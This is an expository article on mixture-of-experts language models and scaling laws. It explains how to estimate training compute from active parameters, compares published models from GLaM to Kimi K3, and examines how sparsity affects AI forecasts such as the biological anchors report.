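# Conditional computation and forecasts of AI scaling

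## Scaling laws, training compute and mixture-of-experts models

In conditional computation, each input passes through only part of a neural network. Its main form today is the mixture of experts (MoE), in which a small component called a router sends each piece of text to a few of many parallel subnetworks. The network can therefore have far more parameters than it uses for any one piece of text. *Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which the model uses 104 billion at a time, or about one in 27.

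Many of the rules behind forecasts of AI progress come from dense models, which use every parameter on every piece of text. In a dense model, the parameter count determines how much computation it takes to process text, so forecasters can infer size, computation and expected quality from one another. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only some of its parameters on each piece of text, so its total size no longer determines the computation, and some of the other relationships change too.

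### Parameters, tokens and the factor of six

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network, nearly all of them entries in large matrices. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training on a large amount of text adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the correct next token. The loss measures the remaining error as the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better. A loss of 1.94 (with natural logarithms) corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%.

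A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the number of FLOP that training mathematically requires, whatever machine does the work. For dense models there is a standard approximation, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens.

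The factor of six comes from counting operations per parameter. In the forward pass, the network multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two FLOP. The backward pass calculates how the loss would change if each parameter changed. It takes about twice as much work, or four FLOP, because it needs derivatives for both the parameters and the signals between layers. The total is six FLOP per parameter per token.

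The $6ND$ rule leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with one another, which is a small share of the total when the text is short relative to the model's width. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations individually for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times $6ND$. The rule is therefore far more accurate than most other inputs to a forecast.

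### Splitting a compute budget between size and data

With $C$ fixed, a larger $N$ means a smaller $D$. To find the best split, Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, trained more than 400 dense models and fitted a formula to their losses:

$$L = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + e$$

A fitted formula of this kind is called a scaling law. The constant $e$, fitted at 1.69, is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The first term is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the second is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The other fitted values were $a = 406.4$, $\alpha = 0.34$, $b = 410.7$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

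DeepMind's earlier model Gopher shows what the formula is good for. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a second model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Putting both through the formula gives:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Size penalty, $a/N^{\alpha}$ | 0.052 | 0.083 |
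| Data penalty, $b/D^{\beta}$ | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher was too big for the amount of text it was trained on. As predicted, Chinchilla did better, scoring 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

The best split for any budget follows from a short calculation. Replace $D$ with $C/(6N)$, and the loss depends on $N$ alone. As $N$ grows, the size penalty falls and the data penalty rises. The minimum lies where the two effects cancel, at

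$$N_{opt} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha a}{\beta b}\right)^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were equal, the exponent would be one half, and compute-optimal model size would grow with the square root of compute. They are nearly equal, and Hoffmann and colleagues got an exponent of 0.46 from the formula, and 0.49 and 0.50 from two methods that do not rely on it. The rest of the added compute goes to training on more tokens, so the number of tokens also grows with roughly the square root of compute. A hundred times the compute therefore calls for about ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens.

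People usually remember the square-root rule as 20 tokens per parameter, Chinchilla's ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the 20 as a calibration on real training runs, since it does not follow cleanly from the fitted coefficients. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the fit, cites later work in which higher-quality data lowered the best ratio. The rule gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but developers also care about running costs. They now deliberately go far above 20, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

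The rule also replaced an earlier one from Kaplan and colleagues, who had found an exponent of 0.73 and so recommended that a tenfold larger budget go mostly into size (5.5 times the parameters, 1.8 times the tokens). Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to Kaplan's fixed training schedule and very small models. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points instead to the parameters that turn tokens into vectors, which Kaplan's team left out of its count and Hoffmann's team included. Choosing which parameters to count was enough to distort a scaling law for dense models, where the choice concerns a small part of the network, and in an MoE model it can concern more than nine tenths of the network.

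### One token through an MoE layer

Most large language models are transformers. In each transformer layer, attention lets each token take in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token separately. The feed-forward networks hold a large part of the model's parameters. *From Mixtral to Kimi K3* (Deng, 2026) explains that a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the single feed-forward network with several, called experts, and adds a router to choose among them.

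Take an invented layer with eight experts, two of which run on each token. The token arrives as a list of 500 numbers. The router multiplies that list by a 500-by-8 matrix and gets eight scores. Say expert 3 scores 2.0, expert 7 scores 1.0 and the others score less. The layer keeps the top two and converts their scores into weights that add up to one, using the exponential function: $e^{2}/(e^{2}+e^{1}) = 0.73$ for expert 3, and 0.27 for expert 7. Both experts process the token. If the first number in expert 3's output is 2 and the first in expert 7's is −1, the layer's output begins with $0.73 \times 2 - 0.27 \times 1 = 1.19$. The other six experts do no work at all. In symbols,

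$$y = \sum_i G_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ on token $x$, and $G_i(x)$ is its weight, which is zero for every expert outside the top few.

The next token may go to a different pair of experts, and the next layer has its own router and experts. The experts' roles emerge during training, as the router is adjusted along with the rest of the model, rather than being assigned. They need not match any subject a person would name.

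This parameter count assumes that each expert has two 500-by-1,000 matrices, or one million parameters, and that attention has another million. The right-hand column shows the same layer with 64 experts instead of eight.

| | 8 experts, 2 run | 64 experts, 2 run |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Router | 4,000 | 32,000 |
| All experts | 8,000,000 | 64,000,000 |
| **Total parameters** | 9,004,000 | 65,032,000 |
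| **Active parameters** | 3,004,000 | 3,032,000 |
| **Sparsity ratio** | 3.0 | 21.4 |

A model's total parameters are all the parameters it stores, and their number is the usual measure of its capacity. Its active parameters are those it uses to process one token. The sparsity ratio is total parameters divided by active parameters. Going from eight experts to 64 multiplies the total by seven but raises the arithmetic per token by 1%. All 65 million parameters must still be kept in memory, since any of them may be needed for the next token.

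Researchers measure sparsity in different ways, which makes papers hard to compare. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses the share of experts that stay idle, while *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the share that run. Kimi K3 runs 16 of 896 routed experts plus two that are always on, so it scores 98.2% on the first measure (counting routed experts only) and 2.0% on the second. Its sparsity ratio, the number of parameters it stores for each one it uses, is only 27, rather than the 50 or more that either score might imply, because attention and the other permanent parts run on every token.

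Designers can also change the size of the experts. If they split each of the eight experts in half and run four of the 16 smaller ones instead of two of the original eight, the total and active parameter counts stay the same apart from the router, but the number of possible combinations rises from 28 to 1,820. Many models also have shared experts, which run on every token and hold information useful for all tokens.

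The router in a mixture-of-experts model tends to keep choosing the same few experts. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini et al., 2017) reports that this imbalance reinforces itself, because the favored experts train faster and are then chosen more often. The neglected experts add to the parameter count without adding much ability. Imbalance also slows computation, since experts usually sit on different chips and the other chips must wait for an overloaded one. Designers commonly balance the load by adding to the loss a penalty that is smallest when every expert gets an equal share of the tokens.

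### From early proposals to trillion-parameter models

Jacobs and colleagues proposed the mixture of experts in 1991 as a complete model rather than a layer. In 2013 Eigen and colleagues put several mixtures inside one deep network. The same year, *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) described what is still the aim, which is to train much larger models with the same amount of computation by not visiting every parameter for every example. *Conditional Computation in Neural Networks for faster models* (2015) gives the example of a network that needs to run only its vehicle detectors when an image seems to show a car.

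Conditional computation had little success for some years, and Shazeer and colleagues, most of them at Google, blamed practical obstacles. Graphics chips are much faster at arithmetic than at branching. They also work efficiently only on large batches, and splitting a batch among many experts leaves each with a small one. Chips compute much faster than they can exchange data with each other. The datasets were also small, at most 600,000 images, which is hardly enough to train billions of parameters.

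Their 2017 paper dealt with these problems by using bigger combined batches, experts that did more computation for each number sent over the network, and a balancing penalty. In one series of language models, they held computation at about eight million multiply-and-add steps per word and raised the number of experts to 4,096, with four running at a time. The 4,096-expert model had 24% lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss) than a model with four experts that always ran. It also slightly beat the best published dense result at equal passes over the data, with 6% of the computation. These were recurrent networks, which transformers later displaced, but the central claim also held for transformers. The largest model in the paper had 137 billion parameters.

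Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, applied the mixture-of-experts method to transformers with up to a trillion parameters and simplified it by sending each token to a single expert. They proposed treating parameter count as an axis of scaling separate from computation. After 100,000 training steps, a Switch model with 128 experts had a loss of 1.56, compared with 1.73 for a dense model with the same FLOP per token and 1.55 for a dense model that used much more computation per token. On the same chips, however, the Switch model processed 1,000 examples a second, while the dense model with the same FLOP per token processed 1,600.

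Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models were common by 2026. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a review, calls MoE the main way production systems separate a model's capacity from the compute needed to run it. Many developers include both total and active parameter counts in a model's name. For example, "770B-A49B" in the *LLM Architecture Gallery*, Sebastian Raschka's catalogue of 102 models as of September 2026, marks a model with 770 billion total and 49 billion active parameters.

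The table below gives sizes for six models. Mixtral's come from Deng, and Kimi K2's from the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* gives the sizes for Google's Gemma 4, and Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026) gives those for Marin, a model from an open research project. Stegmüller's *Qwen4-Max* (2026) gives those for Alibaba's model.

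| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Sparsity ratio | Routed experts per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 3.6 | 2 of 8 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 32 | 8 of 384 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 25.2 billion | 3.8 billion | 6.6 | 8 of 128 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 | 16 of 896 |
| Marin 535B-A23B | 535 billion | 23 billion | 23 | 8 of 384 |
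| Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion | 71 billion | 34 | – |

All the later models are much sparser than Mixtral, but sparsity hasn't risen steadily. From Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, total parameters grew by a factor of 2.7 and active parameters by a factor of 3.2, so computation per token grew faster than capacity. Some developers also still release dense models. Google offers Gemma 4 in a sparse version and a dense version with 31 billion parameters. The dense version scores somewhat higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU (85.2 against 82.6), but does several times as much arithmetic per token.

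### The chain behind a forecast

A forecast based on scaling laws estimates how much hardware a budget buys, how much compute that hardware provides, what loss the compute achieves, and what abilities the loss implies. In a hypothetical example, a developer training a dense model rents 10,000 chips for 100 days at two dollars per chip-hour, which costs 48 million dollars. If each chip can do at most $10^{15}$ FLOP per second and the training run uses 40% of that peak for required computation (its utilization), the run performs about $3.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, $C = 6ND$ becomes $C = 120N^2$, so the compute-optimal model has about 540 billion parameters and trains on about 11 trillion tokens. The Chinchilla formula then predicts a loss of 1.82. Quadrupling the budget doubles the parameters and the tokens and lowers the predicted loss to 1.80. The formula doesn't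 predict what a model with that loss will be able to do, so forecasters estimate this from earlier models' test results.

Sparsity first affects this chain at $6ND$, the rule for estimating training compute. Abnar and colleagues find that the rule still gives a good estimate for MoE models if $N$ is the number of active parameters. Using Kimi K3's total parameter count instead would overstate its training compute by a factor of 27.

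Conditional computation also changes the relationship between compute and loss. The parameters that a sparse model leaves idle on each token add almost no arithmetic but still lower the loss, so a scaling law for sparse models needs a term for sparsity. Optimal model size still seems to grow roughly with the square root of compute. Tian and colleagues measured size as FLOP per token, held the MoE design fixed, and found that optimal size grew with compute to the power 0.51, compared with 0.54 for dense models. At any given compute budget, though, their best MoE model did less computation per token than the best dense model and trained on more text, so using MoE also changes how much data is needed.

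Mixture-of-experts models change the hardware step of a forecast because every parameter needs memory and tokens must travel between chips to reach their experts, which can reduce utilization below a dense model's. After training, the developer must still keep the whole model in memory to serve users.

The link between loss and ability seems more reliable. Abnar and colleagues found that pretraining loss predicted results on language understanding, common sense and world knowledge equally well at every level of sparsity. The exception was reading comprehension, where sparser models did worse than denser ones with the same loss. They suspect that the sparser models do too little computation per token for such tasks. If so, letting these models write out their reasoning before answering should help, and in a follow-up test it helped MoE models more than dense ones with a similar number of active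 parameters.

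## Estimating training compute when most parameters are idle

The $6ND$ rule works for MoE models if $N$ counts only active parameters. An expert that the router passes over multiplies nothing for that token in the forward pass and needs no derivatives in the backward pass, so its parameters add nothing to the six FLOP per parameter. The rule becomes

$$C \approx 6\,N_{active}\,D$$

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives

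$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) = 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Using DeepSeek-V3's total parameter count instead of its active count would give an estimate of $6.0 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, 18 times as high. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from the same year, was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 therefore took about a twelfth of Llama's compute if we count active parameters, but would have taken 1.6 times as much if we counted total parameters. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives chip-hours for the two runs that differ by a factor of 11, which fits the estimate from active parameters and rules out the one from total parameters.

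*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University, allows a cleaner comparison between two models from one developer. The institute trained a dense model with 35 billion parameters and an MoE model with 37 billion on the same 22 trillion tokens. The MoE model has about a seventh as many active parameters as the dense one, so by the rule it took about a seventh of the compute. An estimate based on total parameters would imply that it took slightly more. The MoE model matched the dense model or came within a few points of it on every benchmark.

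The open research project Marin has published compute figures for three training runs that used nearly equal amounts of compute. Dial gives the figures for two MoE models, and FriendliAI's *About Delphi* gives them for Delphi, a dense model.

| | Delphi | 129B-A16B | Snowball, 67B-A2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 25 billion | 129 billion | 67 billion |
| Active parameters | 25 billion | 16 billion | 2 billion |
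| Training tokens | 0.6 trillion | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |
| FLOP, from active parameters | $0.9 \times 10^{23}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{23}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ |
| FLOP, from total parameters | $0.9 \times 10^{23}$ | $7.7 \times 10^{23}$ | $40 \times 10^{23}$ |
| FLOP, as published | $1 \times 10^{23}$ | $1 \times 10^{23}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ |

Marin's researchers may well have used the rule to calculate their own figures, so the match is weaker evidence than the chip-hours. The match does show that developers count compute this way.

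After each batch of tokens, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) updates every expert that the batch used. A batch of millions of tokens uses nearly all the experts, so this part of training involves nearly every stored parameter. It adds little compute because it happens once per batch rather than once per token. Marin's largest model, 535B-A23B, processed 46.1 million tokens per step, so even an optimizer that used 100,000 FLOP per stored parameter at every step would have added less than 1% to the run's compute.

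### Errors in the active count

Developers round active parameters and don't all count the same things. The institute calls its smaller MoE model 36B-A4B, but its table of architectures lists 4.7 billion active parameters, excluding the two vocabulary matrices. One of these turns tokens into vectors by looking up a row, which takes almost no arithmetic. The other turns the final vector into a score for each of 250,624 possible tokens, and it uses all of its 0.64 billion parameters for every token. The rule should therefore use about 5.3 billion active parameters, a third more than the 4 billion in the model's name. For the dense 32B model, the same correction is only 5%. Parts that are active for every token make up a larger share of the active parameters in a small, sparse model, so the choice of what to count matters more.

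The rule leaves out the comparison of tokens in attention, which is also a larger share of the work in a sparse model. This comparison takes roughly $2nd$ FLOP per token in each layer of the forward pass, where $n$ is the length of the text and $d$ the combined width of the attention heads. Routing among feed-forward experts doesn't reduce it. With the institute's layer sizes and its training sequences of 8,192 tokens, and assuming ordinary attention over the whole sequence, the omitted work equals about 13% of the rule's estimate for the dense 32B model and about 30% for the MoE model. So the rule is less accurate for sparse models than for dense ones, where Hoffmann and colleagues found errors of 1–10%, but a 30% error is still far smaller than a factor of 18.

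For very long texts, the active parameter count is a poor measure of computation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares DeepSeek's V4-Pro with its predecessor, V3.2, on text of a million tokens. V4-Pro has more active parameters but needs only 27% as much arithmetic per token, because DeepSeek compressed the part of attention that grows with length. Developers do most of their pretraining on much shorter text (Marin started at 4,000 tokens and extended to 65,000), so this affects estimates of the compute needed to run a model more than estimates of training compute.

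Larger errors come from guessing the active count. Before Moonshot published the active count of Kimi K3, the DeepLearning.AI article *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated it at 50 billion, but it is 104 billion. Since 16/896 of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters is exactly 50 billion, the estimate probably treated the whole model as routed experts and missed most of the permanent parts. The same shortcut gives 22 billion for Kimi K2, which has 33 billion active parameters, and 16 billion for the institute's largest model, which has 24 billion. A forecaster who has only the expert counts can expect this shortcut to underestimate the active count by a third to a half.

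Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion parameters in total, not the 56 billion its name suggests (eight times 7 billion). The total is lower because, as Deng points out, only the feed-forward networks exist eight times, while attention and the other shared parts are counted once.

### When the active count varies by token

In most MoE models, every token uses the same number of experts. LongCat-Flash, which the Chinese company Meituan released in 2025, is an exception. Each of its MoE layers has 512 ordinary experts and 256 "zero-computation" experts, which return their input unchanged. The router picks 12 of the 768 for each token. A token uses between 18.6 billion parameters, if all 12 are zero-computation experts, and 31.3 billion, if all 12 are ordinary. The zero-computation experts are meant to reduce the arithmetic done on tokens that are easy to process.

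The total is then a sum over tokens, and the rule needs only the average:

$$C \approx 6\sum_{i=1}^{D} N_i = 6\,\bar{N}_{active}\,D$$

Meituan steers the router during training so that about eight of the 12 chosen experts perform computation. That gives $18.6 + \tfrac{8}{12} \times 12.7 = 27$ billion active parameters, which is the average Meituan reports. With a little over 20 trillion training tokens, training compute was about $3.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The range of active parameters alone would only narrow the estimate to between $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ and $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

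The average depends on both the text and the model. Users who send mostly hard tokens would raise it, so the average measured during training may not hold when the model is in use. The average over the training tokens is the right one for estimating training compute.

### Documented models from 2021 to 2026

The table applies the rule to figures that developers have published for their own models, including those in *Kimi K2* (2025), the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) and the reports on K2-Horizon and DeepSeek-V4. GLaM is Google's model, Qwen3 is Alibaba's, and Llama 3.1 is a dense model included for comparison. Token counts cover pretraining only. Including K2-Horizon's later "mid-training" stage, which used another 1.9 trillion tokens, would add about 13% to its compute.

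| Model | Year | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Sparsity ratio | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute ($10^{24}$ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLaM | 2021 | 1,200 | 97 | 12 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.35 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2023 | 47 | 13 | 3.6 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 2024 | 236 | 21 | 11 | 8.1 | 390 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 2024 | 405 | 405 | 1 | 15.6 | 39 | 38 |
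| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 | 37 | 18 | 14.8 | 400 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2025 | 235 | 22 | 11 | 36 | 1,640 | 4.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1,040 | 32.6 | 32 | 15.5 | 480 | 3.0 |
| LongCat-Flash | 2025 | 560 | 27 (average) | 21 | 20+ | 740+ | 3.2+ |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 400 | 13 | 31 | 17 | 1,310 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 | 13 | 22 | 32 | 2,460 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 33 | 33 | 670 | 9.7 |
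| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2,800 | 104 | 27 | – | – | – |
| Marin 535B-A23B | 2026 | 535 | 23 | 23 | 18 | 780 | 2.5 |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 2026 | 379 | 23.6 | 16 | 15.1 | 640 | 2.1 |

Neither Mistral's paper on Mixtral nor the model card of Kimi K3 gives a token count, but K3's training compute can be estimated using token counts from other models. If Moonshot used no more text than for Kimi K2, the run took about $1.0 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. If it used 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, the run took about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. In either case, K3 probably took less compute to train than Llama 3.1 405B, despite having seven times as many parameters.

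Total parameter count is a poor guide to training compute, even among the MoE models. Trinity Large has 1.7 times as many parameters as Qwen3 but took less than a third of the compute. GLaM is larger than all but two of the later models but took the least compute of any model with a known token count.

### Does capacity grow faster than compute?

People often describe conditional computation as a way to let capacity grow faster than compute. Whether it has done so depends on how quickly models have become sparser. Let $r$ be the sparsity ratio and $k$ the number of training tokens per active parameter. Then $D = kN_{active}$, so $C = 6kN_{active}^2$, and solving for size gives

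$$N_{active} = \sqrt{\frac{C}{6k}}, \qquad N_{total} = r\sqrt{\frac{C}{6k}}$$

If $k$ has its compute-optimal value, this formula gives the compute-optimal total size. It also holds for any model when $k$ is the value the developer actually used, because it only rearranges the compute rule.

If compute rises tenfold while $k$ stays fixed, active parameters rise by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. With a constant sparsity ratio, total parameters rise by the same factor, so capacity grows much more slowly than compute. For total parameters to rise tenfold, the sparsity ratio must also rise by a factor of about 3.2, or by more if $k$ increases.

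In terms of growth factors, total size grows by the factor for $r$ times the square root of the factor for $C$ divided by the factor for $k$. Applied to pairs of models from the table, this gives:

| From and to | Sparsity ratio | Tokens per active parameter | Compute | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLaM (2021) to DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | × 2.6 | × 108 | × 28 | × 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2 (2024) to DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | × 2.9 | × 1.7 | × 9.5 | × 6.8 |
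| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) to Kimi K2 (2025) | × 1.8 | × 1.2 | × 0.9 | × 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) to DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | × 33 | × 17 | × 0.26 | × 4.0 |

Capacity clearly grew faster than compute in the last two rows. Switching from a dense model to a sparse one can alone multiply $r$ by 30, which far outweighs every other effect. Kimi K2 also has about 50% more parameters than DeepSeek-V3, with slightly less compute, because it is nearly twice as sparse.

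DeepSeek's own models are the better test of a sustained trend, because the company was already building MoE models at the start. Its compute rose almost tenfold in two years and its sparsity ratio nearly tripled, close to the required 3.2-fold increase. But DeepSeek also used more tokens per active parameter, so the ratio would have had to quadruple for total parameters to keep pace with compute. Total parameters grew 6.8 times while compute grew 9.5 times. If they had grown only with the square root of compute, they would have increased 3.1 times.

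In Moonshot's latest step, from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, active parameters grew faster than total parameters, so training compute probably grew faster than capacity here too. Capacity could have kept pace only if Moonshot had cut the training text from 15.5 trillion tokens to about 13 trillion. That seems unlikely, because other developers were using more.

The premise fails badly over five years. GLaM had 1.2 trillion parameters in 2021, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only a third more, though it took 28 times the compute to train. Google trained GLaM on only six tokens per active parameter, and nearly all the compute that developers have added since has gone into training on more text. A forecaster who started with Mixtral in 2023 would instead see total parameters grow 60-fold by Kimi K3. Mixtral was small for its time, so starting there makes growth in capacity look faster than it was.

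The table lacks the data that matter most to forecasts, because the companies with the most compute don't publish these numbers. Every MoE model with a known token count used less than a third of Llama 3.1's compute. Closed models could be much larger, and their sparsity may have changed differently over time.

Still, the formula limits what is plausible. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At 4.5-fold growth and fixed $k$, total parameters could grow as fast as compute only if the sparsity ratio more than doubled every year. Starting from Kimi K3's 27, the ratio would pass 1,000 within five years. The highest ratio in the table is 33, and the most recent models are all below it. In its launch post for *Kimi K3*, Moonshot wrote that its models had held the record for open-model size for nine of the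 previous twelve months. Over roughly that year, the record rose from about 1 trillion to 2.8 trillion parameters, slower growth than Epoch estimated for compute.

Developers often fix their compute budget first and then choose a model's size. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 519 billion total and 33 billion active parameters. Its developers had about four months and a fixed budget, so they first calculated how many FLOP they could use, then balanced model size against training tokens. Marin likewise started from 768 chips and a December deadline. A forecaster who knows the compute budget therefore still has to guess both $r$ and $k$ to estimate the size.

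### Estimating compute for closed models

When a developer publishes neither active parameters nor tokens, forecasters can estimate compute from the hardware instead:

$$C \approx \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilization}$$

This formula doesn't use a parameter count, so sparsity can't make the estimate wrong by a factor of 18 or 27. The inputs come from company statements, news reports, leaks and satellite images of data centers.

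Both methods can be applied to OpenAI's GPT-4, though only with unconfirmed figures. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in July 2023 that GPT-4 was an MoE model with about 1.8 trillion total and 280 billion active parameters, trained on about 13 trillion tokens. The active-parameter rule gives $2.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, whereas using the total parameter count would give $1.4 \times 10^{26}$. SemiAnalysis also reported that training used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at 32–36% utilization. An A100 has a peak of $3.12 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second, so the midpoints of those ranges also give $2.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Both sets of inputs come from the same report, so their agreement shows that the report is internally consistent but doesn't confirm its figures.

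The weak point of the hardware method is utilization, especially for sparse models. Marin's largest run provides a check because its training compute is known. Dial planned for about 80 days of training on 768 GB200 chips. If each of these is a single processor with a peak of about $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second, a forecaster who assumed 40% utilization would have estimated $5.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The active-parameter rule gives $2.5 \times 10^{24}$, which implies utilization of about 19%. The 40% assumption, though reasonable for dense models, would have doubled the estimate. For a closed model, the peak is also uncertain, since chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

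Researchers have also tried to infer the size of closed models from how well they answer factual questions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tests models on seven tiers of facts and converts the scores into an estimated parameter count. The original Kimi K2 answered 99% of the first tier and 12% of the last. The estimates for four versions of Kimi K2, which all have about 1 trillion parameters, ranged from 682 billion to 1.4 trillion. Each was within about 40% of the true count, but the highest was about twice the lowest even though the models are the same size.

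Stored knowledge depends mostly on total parameters, so even a perfect estimate of this kind would not determine training compute. A closed model with 1 trillion parameters could have 30 billion active or, if it is dense, all of them. The probes would be more useful together with a hardware estimate, because a forecaster who knows $C$ and $N_{total}$ can use the formula above to narrow down the combinations of $r$ and $k$, though not to a single one.

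### Forecasts that used parameter counts as a bridge

Early forecasts often started from parameter counts because developers published them. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch, in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (2022), found that language models had grown by five orders of magnitude between 2018 and 2022. Growth at that rate from 1 trillion parameters in 2022 would have led to $10^{17}$ parameters by 2026, more than 30,000 times as many as Kimi K3 has.

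GLaM had seven times as many parameters as GPT-3 but took only about 10% more compute to train ($3.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP against $3.2 \times 10^{23}$). The increase from GPT-3 to GLaM therefore looks large on a chart of parameter counts but is barely visible on a chart of training compute.

In 2021 Andrew Feldman, the head of the chip company Cerebras, told *Wired* that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters. Suppose a forecaster had taken that number and tried to turn it into compute. The result depends on two further assumptions:

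| | GPT-3's 300 billion tokens | 20 tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | $1.8 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | $1.2 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP |
| Sparsity ratio of 27 | $6.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP |

Training compute can vary by more than five orders of magnitude for the same parameter count. A forecaster in 2021 could not have known Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, which was published in 2022, but could have known about sparse models, which had already reached a trillion parameters. Extrapolating compute directly would have avoided the need to estimate either the token ratio or the share of parameters in use.

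Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used parameters in a more careful way. Cotra wanted to know how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. The main scenarios assumed that such a model would do about as much computation as a human brain, with a central estimate of $10^{16}$ FLOP for each second of the model's experience. In outline, the formula was

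$$C = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here $F$ is computation per second of experience, $H$ is how many seconds of experience it takes to get one useful piece of feedback, and $KP^{\alpha}$ is how many pieces of feedback a model with $P$ parameters needs to learn from. Data needs therefore grow with $P$, and Cotra's central value for $\alpha$ was about 0.8. To get $P$ from $F$, Cotra assumed a ratio of computation to parameters like that of existing neural networks.

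The units work, since FLOP per second times seconds per sample times samples gives FLOP. The formula also agrees with the $6PD$ rule for language models. If each sample is one token, $F \times H$ is $6P$ in a dense model, and training on $D$ samples takes $6PD$ FLOP. Chinchilla's later finding corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 1.

Sparsity breaks the assumed ratio. Writing $\rho$ for computation per parameter, so that $P = F/\rho$, gives

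$$C = H K F^{1+\alpha} \rho^{-\alpha}$$

A network with a sparsity ratio of 27 has a $\rho$ 27 times lower than a dense one. Taken literally, the formula then implies that it needs $27^{0.8}$, or about 14, times as much training compute. The network does as much arithmetic per second as the dense one but has 27 times as many parameters, which the formula treats as requiring much more data.

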